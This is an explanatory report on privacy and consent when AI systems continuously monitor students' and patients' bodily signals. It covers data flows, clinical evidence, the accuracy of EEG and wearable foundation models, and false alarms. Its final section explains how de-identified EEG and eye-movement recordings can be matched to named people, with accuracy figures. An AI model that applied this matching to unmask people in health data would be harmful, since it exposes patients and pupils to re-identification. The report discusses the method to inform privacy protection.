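# Privacy and consent in continuous physiological monitoring of students and patients by AI systems

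## What is recorded from students and patients, and where the data goes

Continuous physiological monitoring means recording a person's bodily signals without a break, or at short intervals, over hours, days or longer. These signals include pulse, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements and the electrical activity of the brain. Intensive care units have monitored patients this way for decades, using wires and bedside screens. The practice has since spread to ordinary hospital wards, homes and, on a much smaller scale, classrooms. Sensors now fit into a patch, wristband or headband. Machine-learning models can turn the sensor data into inferences, which are conclusions about the wearer that the wearer did not supply, such as a warning that a patient is getting worse or a score for a pupil's attention.

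Privacy and consent are difficult here because patients and students can tell that they are wearing a patch or wristband, but can't see what a program calculates from the signal, who receives the result or how long anyone keeps it. They also depend on the institution that does the recording, which makes it awkward to refuse.

### What the sensors measure

An eye tracker is a camera, usually with a near-infrared lamp, that films the eye. Software works out where the person is looking from the position of the pupil and the lamp's reflection on the cornea. It also measures pupil width, which changes with mental effort and arousal as well as room light. Screen-mounted trackers commonly take 60 to a few hundred images a second, and laboratory models take 1,000 or more. Eye trackers are hard to use in classrooms. *A Survey of EEG-Based Approaches to Classroom Attention Assessment in Education*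 (2025) lists head movement, glasses and eyelids that cover the pupil as sources of bad data, and adds that eye-movement habits vary too much between students for one model of attention to fit them all.

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, as voltages of a few millionths of a volt. A clinical recording typically uses about 20 electrodes at standard positions, and in intensive care it may run for days while doctors look for seizures. Headbands for students are much simpler. *NeuroPilot* (Islam, Ishtiaque and colleagues, 2025) describes an attention monitor for online lectures built around a consumer headband called FocusCalm. The headband has three dry electrodes on the forehead, but two serve as reference and ground, so it records a single channel of brain activity at 250 readings a second. Along with this signal, the maker's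 software supplies eight ready-made values, including its own inferred scores for attention and meditation.

Research wristbands combine several sensors. One measures the pulse by shining light into the skin and detecting how much comes back, which changes as each heartbeat pushes blood through the small vessels. Another measures skin conductance, which rises with sweating and so with nervous arousal, by passing a tiny current between two electrodes. An accelerometer records movement along three axes, and a thermometer records skin temperature.

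A camera can read pulse and breathing without touching the person. Oliveira, Simões and colleagues (2026) describe three types in *Unobtrusive Sensing at Home Towards Healthcare 5.0*. Ordinary colour cameras detect slight changes in skin colour as blood flows and small body movements with each breath. Near-infrared cameras do the same in the dark, with a weaker signal. Thermal cameras register body heat and capture no ordinary picture, which eases some privacy worries, but they cost more. Movement and changing light interfere with camera readings.

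Xie, Yang and Liu (2026), in *A Multi-Modal Classroom Engagement Assessment and Seating Optimization Framework*, put an Empatica E4 research wristband on 23 pupils at a secondary school in southern China. The table below shows how much data the wristband and the headband would record in a six-hour school day, based on the sampling rates from that study and from the headband.

| Signal | Values per second | Values in six hours |
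|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 4 | 86,400 |
| Pulse | 64 | 1,382,400 |
| Movement (three axes at 32 each) | 96 | 2,073,600 |
| Skin temperature | 4 | 86,400 |
| Whole wristband | 168 | 3,628,800 |
| One-channel EEG headband | 250 | 5,400,000 |

A class of 23 wearing the wristband all day would produce about 83 million values. At four bytes a value, one pupil's day takes up about 15 megabytes, the size of a few phone photographs, so storage costs give a school almost no reason to delete any of it.

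### From the signal to a decision

Xie and colleagues built SetEasy, a system that decides where each pupil should sit. Its wristbands, a camera at the front of the room and a sensor for air quality and noise send data over the school's Wi-Fi to the classroom computer. A program there cleans the signals, for instance by smoothing skin conductance over five seconds and filling gaps in the pulse. It then reduces each lesson to 62 features, which are summary numbers that a model can use. Thirty-six come from the physiological signals, such as the number of peaks in skin conductance and the variation in time between heartbeats. Ten come from the camera, including how often a pupil raises a hand and how long they doze. Eight describe movement, and some of these compare a pupil's movements with those of classmates and the teacher, so one child's score depends partly on other children's recordings.

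A model made of many small decision trees predicts an engagement score from the features. It was trained on short questionnaires that the pupils filled in after each lesson. Once a week, a second program uses the scores to propose a seating plan, which the teacher accepts or changes. The teacher can also tell the program to favour pupils with learning difficulties or attention deficits, which adds facts about a child's health to the sensor data. The classroom computer holds the data at every step. It is less clear how long the raw recordings are kept, because Xie and colleagues write both that raw data is never saved to disk and that the devices upload their data to a folder after each lesson.

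Data from a hospital ward passes through more steps and leaves the building. *Scaling Wireless Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Across an 8-Hospital Health System* (Nguyen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this process at Houston Methodist, a hospital group in Texas. An adhesive chest patch called the BioButton measures the patient's heart rate, breathing rate and skin temperature. A gateway in the patient's room sends the readings to the cloud service of the manufacturer, BioIntelliSense. From there they go to a monitoring dashboard and into the hospital's electronic record, a transfer that can take up to 20 minutes.

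An alert appears in a central monitoring room if a patient's heart rate goes outside 50 to 120 beats a minute or their breathing rate goes outside 8 to 27 breaths a minute. A technician checks the alerts first and dismisses about half. The rest go to a remote nurse, who contacts the bedside nurse or calls the emergency team. Three staff members may therefore look at a patient's data before anyone comes to the bed, and two of them may never meet the patient.

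The hospital keeps the medical record, but the readings also pass through the manufacturer's systems. BioIntelliSense's *Privacy Policy* covers information from the patch, the gateway, the mobile apps, the cloud service and the reports, which the company markets together as "Data-as-a-Service". ClearDATA, a firm that secures health data in the cloud, announced in 2021 that its safeguards supported the BioIntelliSense cloud. If that arrangement still stands, a patient who accepts a chest patch from a hospital also has a relationship with two companies they have probably never heard of.

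### What a continuous record adds to a single test

Nurses on general wards usually take vital signs every four to six hours. The wrist monitor used in the trial *Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O'Connell and colleagues, 2026) stored them every 15 seconds. Over two days, that produces 11,520 readings of each vital sign, compared with 12 from four-hourly rounds. Khanna and colleagues cite earlier research in which nurses on four-hourly rounds missed more than 90% of the episodes when a patient's blood oxygen stayed below 90% for a full hour.

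A long record also establishes a person's baseline. A heart rate of 95 is unremarkable in someone whose usual rate is 85 but a warning in someone whose usual rate is 55, and distinguishing the two requires earlier readings. *Wearable AI to enhance patient safety and clinical decision-making* (Mahajan, Heydari and Powell, 2025) argues that in medicine, uninterrupted data shows trends and variability that isolated measurements miss. The baseline also makes the record more revealing, since any departure from it, such as one caused by a bad night, a fright or a new drug, stands out.

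Continuous recording includes moments that nobody chose to share, whereas people know when a test has begun and can prepare for it or decline it. In one 45-minute mathematics lesson, SetEasy logged 60 yawns, 180 smiles and 8 episodes of dozing, each tied to a seat number. Sensors at home may be harder to notice than a wristband. Oliveira and colleagues use the term "invisible monitoring" for devices hidden in furniture or walls without the person's knowledge.

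Continuous monitoring also gives a model repeated chances to infer something about a person, and to be wrong. Suppose an attention detector mislabels an attentive pupil in one of every hundred checks. If it runs once a minute for six hours, it will wrongly mark that pupil as inattentive three or four times a day, which can add up to many false entries in the pupil's record by the end of term.

### Evidence of benefit

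Hospitals adopt continuous monitoring mainly to catch patients who are getting worse between rounds. More than 70% of in-hospital deaths after surgery happen on general wards, according to *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* (Syan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025). Hospitals also want to save staff time and disturb patients' sleep less. Several units at Houston Methodist lengthened the gap between overnight checks from four hours to between six and eight, and staff estimated, without timing it, that this saved about four hours of work per nursing shift.

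The trial by Khanna and colleagues is the clearest recent test of whether patients benefit from monitoring. For a year, every patient on two surgical wards in North Carolina wore a monitor. About every four weeks, the wards switched between showing nurses the readings and alerts and hiding them except in emergencies. When the readings were hidden, nurses relied on checks every four hours. Among the 798 higher-risk patients in the analysis, the median time with blood oxygen below 90% during the first 48 hours was 71 minutes when staff could see the data and 104 minutes when they could not. Time with low blood pressure or a fast heart rate did not fall significantly. Four patients died and 21 moved to intensive care when staff could see the data, compared with seven and 31 when they could not, but chance could explain these differences.

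So the trial supports the modest claim that patients spend less time short of oxygen when nurses can see a continuous reading. It cannot show whether monitoring saves lives, because with 11 deaths in total it could have detected only an enormous effect. The review *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites meta-analyses that found no significant difference in intensive care admissions or length of stay. They disagree on mortality, as one found a 39% lower risk of death with wearable monitoring and others found no such reduction.

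What happens after an alert may be part of the explanation. *From perception to response* (Dong and Yang, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of wearable monitors on wards and found much better evidence that the devices detect problems than that anyone acts on them. In one study, 878 of 972 alerts concerned technical faults. Of the 94 that concerned the patient's body, reviewers judged 33 to be genuine. In another study, nurses documented no response to an alert in 28% of the monitored cases. Before-and-after studies tend to report larger benefits than randomised trials, but hospitals often introduced training and extra support along with the devices, and those alone could have produced the improvement.

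In *Wearables for tracking mental state in the classroom*, Snoek, Brouwer and colleagues (2025) list the main benefits schools hope to get from wearables: teachers could adapt a lesson when attention drops, find the students who need extra help, and follow an online class that they cannot see. They also ask whether teachers need a device for this, since teachers may already be able to judge their students' concentration by looking.

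The evidence for these hopes is far weaker than the hospital evidence. Islam and colleagues tested their headband's alerts on five people, who watched for five minutes without alerts and then for five minutes with them. Concentration improved significantly (p = 0.007), but there was no control group, the phase with alerts always came second, and the test lasted only ten minutes. Inattention was also easy to detect in the classifier's training data, because half of the examples of it came from people sitting with their eyes closed, which strongly changes the EEG whatever the person is thinking about.

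Xie and colleagues report a bigger effect, with mean engagement rising from 0.30 to 0.70 after SetEasy rearranged the seats. Their figures are hard to reconcile, however. They also report a gain of about 45% after seven cycles, although the system ran weekly and the study lasted four weeks. The study included only 23 pupils from one classroom, so the result is at most a reason to run a proper trial.

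### How common the monitoring is in 2026

Continuous monitoring is routine on some general hospital wards but absent from most. In the largest documented case, Houston Methodist extended the patch to about 2,700 beds between April 2023 and February 2024, covering all adult inpatients outside intensive care. Use of the device exceeded 95%, and Nguyen and colleagues believe this was the first deployment on that scale. *The promise and pragmatics of wearable continuous monitoring on hospital wards* (2026) still describes intermittent observation as the cornerstone of ward surveillance. Syan and colleagues have planned a London study of 200 surgical patients, but it is a research trial rather than routine care. Some psychiatric wards in England use cameras that measure pulse and breathing.

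Published research on monitoring bodily signals in classrooms still consists of pilot studies. In 2025, Snoek and colleagues described wearables that track mental states as still under rapid development. SetEasy ran for a month in one room, and NeuroPilot's training data came from 20 university students, most of them from a single laboratory.

Many adults already use wearable sensors outside schools and clinics. *Wearable Health-Tracking Devices and Adherence to Physical Activity Guidelines Among US Adults* analyses a 2024 national survey in which 40.9% of American adults used a wearable to track their health. *Current use of specific wearables and factors that would motivate future use* (Hajek and König, 2026) found that 34.8% of German adults were using one in January 2026. Some patients share this data with their clinicians, although it was first recorded at home on devices the clinic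 did not choose and does not control. In a survey of 8,000 Americans by the investment firm Rock Health, 59% of wearable owners had discussed their readings with a health professional, and Healthcare Dive reports from the same survey that 30% do so regularly.

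## What models infer about health and mental state

A model infers a diagnosis from a pulse trace or a stretch of EEG by comparing it with recordings from people whose condition is already known. Developers used to build a separate model for each condition, which was expensive. They can now train one large model on unlabelled recordings and adapt it to many conditions, so whoever holds a recording can analyse it for new conditions long after the sensor has come off. Accuracy varies widely. Some models rank people's risk of dementia fairly well from one night of sleep, while those that try to identify emotions from EEG do little better than guessing.

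### Labelled training and pretraining

The older method is supervised learning, in which a model learns one task from labelled examples. For a seizure detector, experts mark each stretch of EEG as "seizure" or "non-seizure", and the model adjusts itself until its outputs match their labels. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurologists may spend days searching recordings for a few minutes of relevant activity, and that a hospital might need ten years to collect 100 cases of a very rare brain disease such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob. The seizure detector also cannot detect depression, which needs its own labels and model.

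A foundation model is first trained on unlabelled recordings. In *BrainWave*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained one on 40,907 hours of brain recordings from 15,997 people. Their program cuts the signal from each electrode into one-second pieces and calculates the strength of each frequency in each piece. It then hides some of the pieces, and the model has to reconstruct them from the rest. This method is called self-supervised pretraining, and no doctor has to label the data because the hidden pieces are the correct answers. After training on about three billion pieces, the model can reduce a new recording to a list of numbers, called an embedding, that captures its main patterns.

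Adapting the model to a particular condition can then be very simple. Yuan and colleagues took a few labelled recordings each from people with and without a condition, and averaged the embeddings in each group. The program assigns a new recording to the group whose average it resembles more. This method, called few-shot classification, leaves the large model unchanged. With more labels, developers can instead fine-tune the model by continuing to train it on the new task.

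The original BrainWave paper does not support Hanley and colleagues' claim that the model needed only five labeled examples to detect early-stage Alzheimer's disease accurately, and fewer than ten to identify children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In that paper, Yuan and colleagues used three or eight examples per group, or six or sixteen in total for a yes-or-no question. Each example in these tests was a segment of five or ten seconds. They describe the patients as having Alzheimer's disease, without calling it early. The strong ADHD result that they single out, with eight examples per group, comes from adults. The figure of five may come from the number of groups into which they divided the participants for testing.

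### Why new inferences become cheap

Once a recording and a pretrained model exist, inferring something new about the wearer takes little extra work. *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026) uses a model trained on 40 million hours of Fitbit data, which reduces all of a person's days of readings to a single embedding. Other researchers have used embeddings from the same family of models to detect high blood pressure, insulin resistance and anxiety, and to classify mood. Each new inference requires some labels and a small extra model, but it can be made without further recording or the wearer's knowledge.

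The tools are also becoming easy to obtain. *OpenMHC* (Schuetz, Bai and colleagues, 2026) released data from 11,894 users of a heart-health app, along with its own open versions of wearable models that Apple and Google had kept private. Qualified researchers can download the data for free after accepting an online agreement. Pretraining is not especially expensive either. BrainWave took 100 hours on four A100 graphics chips, which would cost very roughly a thousand dollars to rent. Hanley and colleagues expect that a company with a sleep headband could add mood monitoring or focus tracking for a fraction of the former cost.

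Not all of this is due to foundation models. Schuetz and colleagues compared several of them with XGBoost, an established decision-tree method, and found that a carefully tuned XGBoost remained highly competitive. A long recording with health questionnaires attached is revealing even when the analyst uses older methods. Pretraining mainly reduces the number of labels and the amount of specialist work an analyst needs for each new question.

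Sixteen short segments may be enough to build a classifier, but not to establish how often it is wrong. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, a researcher needs roughly 140 people known to have the condition, and a similar number without it to measure false alarms equally well. Developers can therefore produce new inferences much faster than anyone can test them, and a school that buys a headband has no easy way to tell which of its features have been tested.

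### How accurate the brain recordings are

The usual measure of accuracy in this field is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen example with the condition than to one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

*Brain4FMs* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory as BrainWave, evaluates 17 pretrained models on 21 public datasets. It tests each model on people whose recordings were not used to fine-tune it. The table gives the results after full fine-tuning, with sample sizes from Yuan and colleagues, who used the same datasets.

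| Condition | People in the dataset | Electrode channels | BrainWave AUROC | Best model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 36 patients, 29 healthy | 19 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| ADHD, ages 7 to 12 | 61 with, 60 without | 19 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| ADHD, adults | 37 with, 42 without | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Major depression | 34 patients, 30 healthy | 19 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Depression score, ages 18 to 24 | 122 in total | 64 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
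| Schizophrenia | 14 patients, 14 healthy | 19 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

BrainWave correctly classified 68% of the Alzheimer's segments and 71% of the children's ADHD segments, each a few seconds long. A clinic would probably do somewhat better by combining many segments from one patient, but a person whose EEG is unusual for some harmless reason would be misclassified repeatedly.

The samples are small, and they also make the task easier than it would be in practice. Yuan and colleagues left out the 23 people in the Alzheimer's dataset who had frontotemporal dementia, so their model only had to separate Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, whereas a doctor often has to work out which dementia a patient has. In the depression dataset of 122 young adults, "depressed" meant scoring above 13 on a standard questionnaire and "healthy" meant a stable score below 7. People in between, who are the hard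 cases for a university counselling service, were in neither group. Even with them excluded, the best model reached only 0.72.

The rankings between models aren't stable either. In its own paper, BrainWave beat an older model, LaBraM, whenever both had the same amount of labelled data, yet in the later benchmark LaBraM scored 0.83 on the Alzheimer's recordings and BrainWave 0.74. The adult ADHD result, an AUROC of 0.96 from two channels, also needs caution. It would be remarkable if it held in a new clinic, but in a group of 79 people the model may have picked up an incidental difference, such as medication or the way staff fitted the electrodes. The much lower figure for children, the group schools would want to screen, is a reason to suspect this.

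Seizures, by contrast, disturb the EEG strongly. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned BrainWave on recordings from electrodes inside the skull at a Czech hospital, then ran it unchanged on similar recordings from the Mayo Clinic in the United States, where it reached an AUROC of 0.94. A model can evidently work at a new hospital with different equipment when the signal it detects is large and doctors agree on what it looks like.

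### Sleep, wearables and eye movements

The broadest claims concern sleep. A hospital sleep study, or polysomnography, records a patient's brain activity, eye movements, muscle tone, heartbeat and breathing overnight. According to *A foundation model for sleep-based risk stratification and clinical outcomes*, clinics often reduce this recording to one number, the count of breathing pauses and shallow breaths per hour. To use the rest of the data, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026), in *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, trained a model named SleepFM on more than 585,000 hours of recordings from about 65,000 people and linked the recordings to later health records.

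SleepFM predicted 130 conditions from one night of sleep data with a C-index of at least 0.75. Stanford Bio-X's *New AI model predicts disease risk while you sleep* explains that the C-index is the share of pairs of people in which the model correctly ranks who will have an event first, such as a heart attack. An earlier version of the paper reports a C-index of 0.85 for dementia, 0.84 for death from any cause, 0.80 for heart failure and 0.79 for chronic kidney disease. Mental disorders were among the categories the model predicted best.

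SleepFM's sample is far larger than those in the EEG studies, and the outcomes come from medical records. But a C-index measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, not each patient's chance of becoming ill. Part of any such ranking reflects age, which alone predicts both dementia and death well. The researchers tested more than 1,000 disease categories, correcting statistically for the number of tests, and SleepFM fell short of the threshold on most of them. The data came from full sleep studies, so the results may not hold for a wristband.

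These inferences matter for privacy because a recording can reveal more than the patient came to find out. Someone who goes to a sleep clinic about snoring expects to learn about their breathing, but the same night's data can now be used to estimate their risk of dementia. They may prefer not to know that risk, and there may be no useful treatment for it.

Wearables collect weaker signals for much longer. *Beyond Sensor Data* (2025) describes an Apple model trained on about 2.5 billion hours of data from 162,000 people. The model uses measures of daily behaviour, such as steps and exercise, instead of raw pulse waves. Schuetz and colleagues tested their open version of it, and several rival models, on 32 outcomes that included diabetes, heart disease and mental well-being. They warn against treating the results as diagnosis or screening. Participants reported their own illnesses, and the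 survey recorded when they answered but not when the illness began. A model that appears to detect diabetes in this data may only be detecting how people live after they are diagnosed.

The sample also limits what can be concluded about pupils or hospital patients. All participants were adults, the median age was 39, 77% were male and 82% were white. Half contributed less than a week of data. Apple's health software does not record whether a device is being worn, so Schuetz and colleagues had to write rules to guess whether hours of stillness meant a resting person or a watch on a bedside table.

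Eye movements also carry health information, and people find them especially hard to control. Hindennach, Elfares and colleagues (2025) note in *REFLECTing SPERET* that gaze can unintentionally reveal cognitive or health-related facts, and they list medical diagnosis and tutoring software among the uses of eye tracking. Researchers have studied gaze as a sign of autism, ADHD, dyslexia and dementia. A child who struggles to read, for example, tends to pause longer on words and jump back more often, and an eye tracker records this. A tutoring program that follows gaze to see whether a pupil has finished a paragraph therefore already collects data that a dyslexia test could use. But a child may also reread because the text is hard or in a second language, so the test would have to distinguish dyslexia from ordinary difficulty. Comparing diagnosed children with fluent readers would not show that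 it can.

### Attention, stress and emotion scores in classrooms

Developers can check a medical model against a diagnosis. Attention and engagement have no equivalent, so developers choose a proxy, and the score measures that proxy. SetEasy's engagement score predicts how a pupil would fill in a questionnaire, and some pupils say they were engaged because they think the teacher wants to hear it. NeuroPilot's training data includes many closed-eye examples, so it may be good at detecting closed eyes, but a student can stare at the screen while thinking about something else.

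Stress scores have a similar weakness, because the arousal that a wristband detects has many causes. A pupil who is frightened of the teacher can produce much the same trace as one who is excited by an experiment or has just run up the stairs. Labelling that arousal "stress" on a dashboard is an interpretation that the sensor data alone can't justify.

In benchmark tests, current models could not reliably identify emotions from EEG. Shen and colleagues tested the 17 models on two well-known EEG datasets, each with four emotional categories. The best AUROC was 0.52 on the first and 0.57 on the second. The highest accuracy on the second was 30%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even a model whose pretraining data included emotion-related recordings did not work reliably on new people.

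Accuracy can be a misleading measure of how well models detect mental workload, which is closer to what schools mean by concentration. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.78 and an accuracy of 75%, but another model, Brant, also reached 75% accuracy while detecting essentially none of the segments it was supposed to find. Most segments in the dataset belonged to the other category, so a program could be right three times out of four by always giving the same answer. A vendor could truthfully advertise 75% accuracy, so a school should ask how accurate a program would be if it always gave the most common answer.

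Measured accuracy also depends heavily on whether the same pupils appear in both the training and the test data. If they do, a model can score well by recognising each pupil's signal, since recordings differ from person to person. Shen and colleagues avoid this by placing all of a person's recordings in either the training data or the test data. A classroom product tested without that precaution may fail when a new class puts on the headbands.

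Models can also perform worse when the device changes. Shen and colleagues shuffled the order of the electrodes during training, then tested with the normal order. BrainWave's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.68 for childhood ADHD and from 0.90 to 0.59 for seizures in children and young people, though some other models hardly changed. A model that depends so much on electrode layout is unlikely to transfer well from a 19-channel hospital cap to a single-channel headband.

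Hanley and colleagues point out that consumer brain sensors react strongly to jaw and face movements and to poor contact through hair. Pupils talk, yawn and chew pens all day. A restless child produces more of this noise than a still one, so a program that mistakes movement for inattention would penalise children with tics or ADHD in particular. Hanley and colleagues think foundation models could separate movement from brain activity better than older software does, but they present this as a hypothetical benefit for consumer devices.

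### False alarms among mostly healthy people

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms when few people have the condition. Suppose a school screens 1,000 pupils, 50 of whom have a condition, using a test that flags 90% of pupils who have it (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The test correctly flags 45 of the 50 pupils and misses five. It also wrongly flags 95 of the other 950, so only 45 of the 140 flags, or 32%, are correct.

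This effect doesn't show up in the EEG studies because they recruit roughly equal numbers of people with and without the condition. The table below shows how the same test performs as the condition becomes rarer. The last row uses 71% for both sensitivity and specificity, about what BrainWave's accuracy on children with ADHD would imply if its error rate were the same in both groups.

| Pupils with the condition, out of 1,000 | Sensitivity and specificity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
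|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 90% | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 50 | 90% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 10 | 90% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 50 | 71% | 36 | 276 | 11% |

A defender of screening could fairly say that a flag is only a reason to look more closely. In the second row of the table, a flagged pupil has a 32% chance of having the condition, compared with 5% for a pupil picked at random, and a proper assessment can establish whether the pupil has it. But finding 45 children with the condition means assessing 140, and the school has to treat each flag as unconfirmed until the assessment is done. Running the same model on the same child again helps little, because whatever caused an error the first time is probably still there.

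Continuous monitoring makes the problem worse by repeating the test. A much better detector might wrongly flag a healthy pupil on only 1% of days. If the days are independent, that pupil would have about a 16% chance (0.99^180) of getting through a 180-day school year without a false flag. The other 84% of healthy pupils would get at least one, which is nearly 800 of the 950 healthy children in the school above.

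Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If they cluster in particular pupils, the system will falsely flag fewer pupils but flag each of them more often. In the extreme case, it would flag the same nine or ten healthy pupils every day, with the same total number of false alarms. That could be more damaging, because a teacher would dismiss one odd reading but may well believe a record that shows the same thing 180 times.

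### How right and wrong inferences do harm

A healthy pupil who is wrongly flagged may face unnecessary assessments, lower expectations from teachers and worried parents. A wrongly flagged patient may get tests or drugs they don't need. Someone wrongly flagged for a disease can ask for a better test, but a pupil whom a headband wrongly scored as inattentive last Tuesday has no way to prove otherwise. Missed cases matter too, since the parents of the five pupils whom the test cleared by mistake may stop looking for an explanation.

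A true inference can harm a person by revealing something they had not chosen to share or did not know. A university that can suspend a student may learn that the student has depression, and an insurer or relative may learn of a patient's dementia risk. Allowing people to correct their records does not prevent this harm, because the inference is accurate.

False and true inferences cause different harms and therefore call for different protections. Better sensors and larger studies reduce false inferences, but they make true ones more revealing and more tempting to use. A vendor who answers a privacy complaint by promising a more accurate model has addressed only the harm from false inferences. Protection from the harm of true ones depends on limits on who may draw an inference and what they may do with it.

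Some people think this worry is premature. Critics call inflated claims about brain technology "neurohype", and the results above give them plenty of support. If the best pretrained models can barely tell four emotions apart in laboratory recordings, a cheap headband in a noisy classroom is not reading students' minds. On this view, people who raise alarms about mental privacy help vendors by taking their advertising at face value.

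Sceptics are largely right that emotion and attention scores are inaccurate in 2026, but this is a poor reason for schools or hospitals to relax. A false score causes harm when a teacher believes it, so low accuracy makes that harm more likely. The sceptics' argument also does not apply to every signal. SleepFM can already usefully rank patients by their risk of 130 conditions from a single night of sleep data, and seizure detection has continued to work when moved between hospitals on two continents.

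Sceptics also have to consider future models, because recordings can outlast the models that first analysed them. An EEG that reveals little about a 12-year-old today may reveal much more to a better model in ten years, when the pupil will be an adult with a job and an insurance policy. The importance of this concern depends on whether accuracy keeps improving and whether anyone has kept the recording. Improvement is uncertain, particularly for emotions, because the signal may not contain the information needed to infer them. Schools and hospitals do control how long they keep the data, but they have to decide before they know what a future model could infer from it.

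## Identifying people from recordings and from trained models

Hospitals and device companies usually remove names from recordings before sharing them, and call the data de-identified. The signal can still identify the person, because brain rhythms, heartbeats and eye movements differ between people and stay fairly stable from day to day. Someone who already holds a named recording of a person can use it to find that person's other recordings. This works well in a group the size of a class or ward, but poorly across a whole population. It can also be possible to work out from a trained model whose data it was trained on. Researchers have shown this for some heart and brain models, but not yet for brain foundation models, which are trained on large datasets.

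### What de-identification removes

The main US health privacy law is HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act. Under its Safe Harbor method, a hospital can treat a record as de-identified after removing 18 types of identifier:

- names, and places smaller than a state (the first three digits of a postcode may stay if enough people live there)
- dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89
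- phone and fax numbers, and email, web and IP addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- serial numbers of vehicles and devices
- full-face photographs, and biometric identifiers such as fingerprints and voiceprints
- any other unique number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify the patient. A chest patch file that meets these requirements omits the patient's name, the date and the patch's serial number, but keeps every reading and the patient's sex, age, state and diagnosis.

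The rule doesn't say whether an EEG or a heart trace is itself a biometric identifier or a unique characteristic. Hospitals that share such recordings treat them as neither, since removing the trace would leave nothing to share. Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia, for example, has released EEGs from about 15,000 patients. Pergolizzi, LeQuang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy* that HIPAA's restrictions end once data is de-identified. The dataset's owner can then sell it without paying the patients. EU law applies a different test.

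A hospital also cannot make the signal anonymous by deleting any single component. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, examined the smooth background of the EEG, whose strength falls from low to high frequencies at a rate that varies between people. When they removed this background, a simple program became 9 to 19 percentage points worse at distinguishing between people using the output of two foundation models, LaBraM and CBraMod. With a third model, REVE, removing it made no measurable difference.

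### Matching a recording to a person

Most research on matching recordings to people comes from researchers who want to replace passwords with brainwaves or eye movements. Someone can use the same method to name the person in a de-identified recording.

The program starts with an enrolled sample, a recording with a name attached. It reduces the sample to a feature vector, a list of numbers such as the embeddings that foundation models produce. It then does the same with the unnamed recording and calculates how similar the two lists are. If the similarity exceeds a chosen threshold, the program reports a match.

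The program's false match rate (often called the "false acceptance" rate) is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. Its false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two recordings of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. Researchers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. Random guessing gives an equal error rate of 50%. At 5%, the program accepts 5 in 100 strangers and rejects 5 in 100 genuine matches.

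### How accurate matching is

In *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2025) ran the largest test of recognising people by their EEG over time. They used recordings of 345 people who memorised words while wearing research caps, averaging 17 sessions each. They trained their program on 230 of these people and tested it on 100 others, using one second of EEG at a time. The equal error rate was 6.7% when the sessions were a day apart and 14.3% after a year. By the fifth year it was 47.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, though few people had sessions that far apart.

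*NeuroShield* (Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe, 2026) describes a newer, more accurate model, trained on the EEGs of 15,762 people, 14,987 of them from the Temple archive, to recognise individuals. After fine-tuning on part of the 345-person collection, the model had an equal error rate of 7.7% on people it hadn't trained on, and 5.5% with four seconds of signal. It also worked with a 14-electrode consumer headset, though less accurately. Patients' hospital EEGs have helped to build a tool for recognising other people from theirs, and anyone can download it for free.

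Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026) tested a more realistic attack in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*. They took two public datasets in which people imagined moving their hands, feet or tongue, and trained programs on one session from each person, labelled with that person's identity. They then tested whether the programs could identify who had produced each recording in a second session. From single trials, the best program identified the right person 90.8% of the time in both datasets. Pooling all the trials in a session identified all nine people in the smaller dataset and 49 of the 54 in the larger. They also built a defence that reduced single-trial accuracy to 15.6% and 9.9%.

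| Signal | People in the dataset | Length of signal | Gap after enrolment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, research caps | 345 | 1 second | 1 day | 6.7% equal error rate |
| EEG, research caps | 345 | 1 second | 1 year | 14.3% equal error rate |
| EEG, research caps, newer model | 345 | 4 seconds | Later sessions, up to years | 5.5% equal error rate |
| EEG, consumer headset, newer model | 30 | 4 seconds | Later sessions | 9.6% equal error rate |
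| EEG, imagined movement | 9 | Whole session | Separate session | 9 of 9 people identified |
| EEG, imagined movement | 54 | Whole session | Separate session | 49 of 54 people identified |

Eye movements identify people at least as well under laboratory conditions. *Assessing the Privacy Risk of Cross-Platform Identity Linkage using Eye Movement Biometrics* (2024) cites models that have error rates below 4% and pick the right person out of hundreds more than 90% of the time. *Evaluating the long-term viability of eye-tracking for continuous authentication in virtual reality* (2025) describes GazeBase, a dataset researchers can use to test such models over long periods. It covers 322 college-age people, recorded in nine rounds over 37 months by a tracker taking 1,000 readings a second. Classroom trackers are usually much slower, and in 2024 it was still unclear whether a model could recognise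 someone on a different make of tracker.

More enrolment data makes identification much more accurate. In *Beyond Gaze Points* (2024), the equal error rate for eye tracking was 13.4% with one enrolled sample per person and 2.2% with many. Without pupil width, the error rates were 19.1% and 3.7%. A school that tracks students' eyes every day would collect far more than one sample per student.

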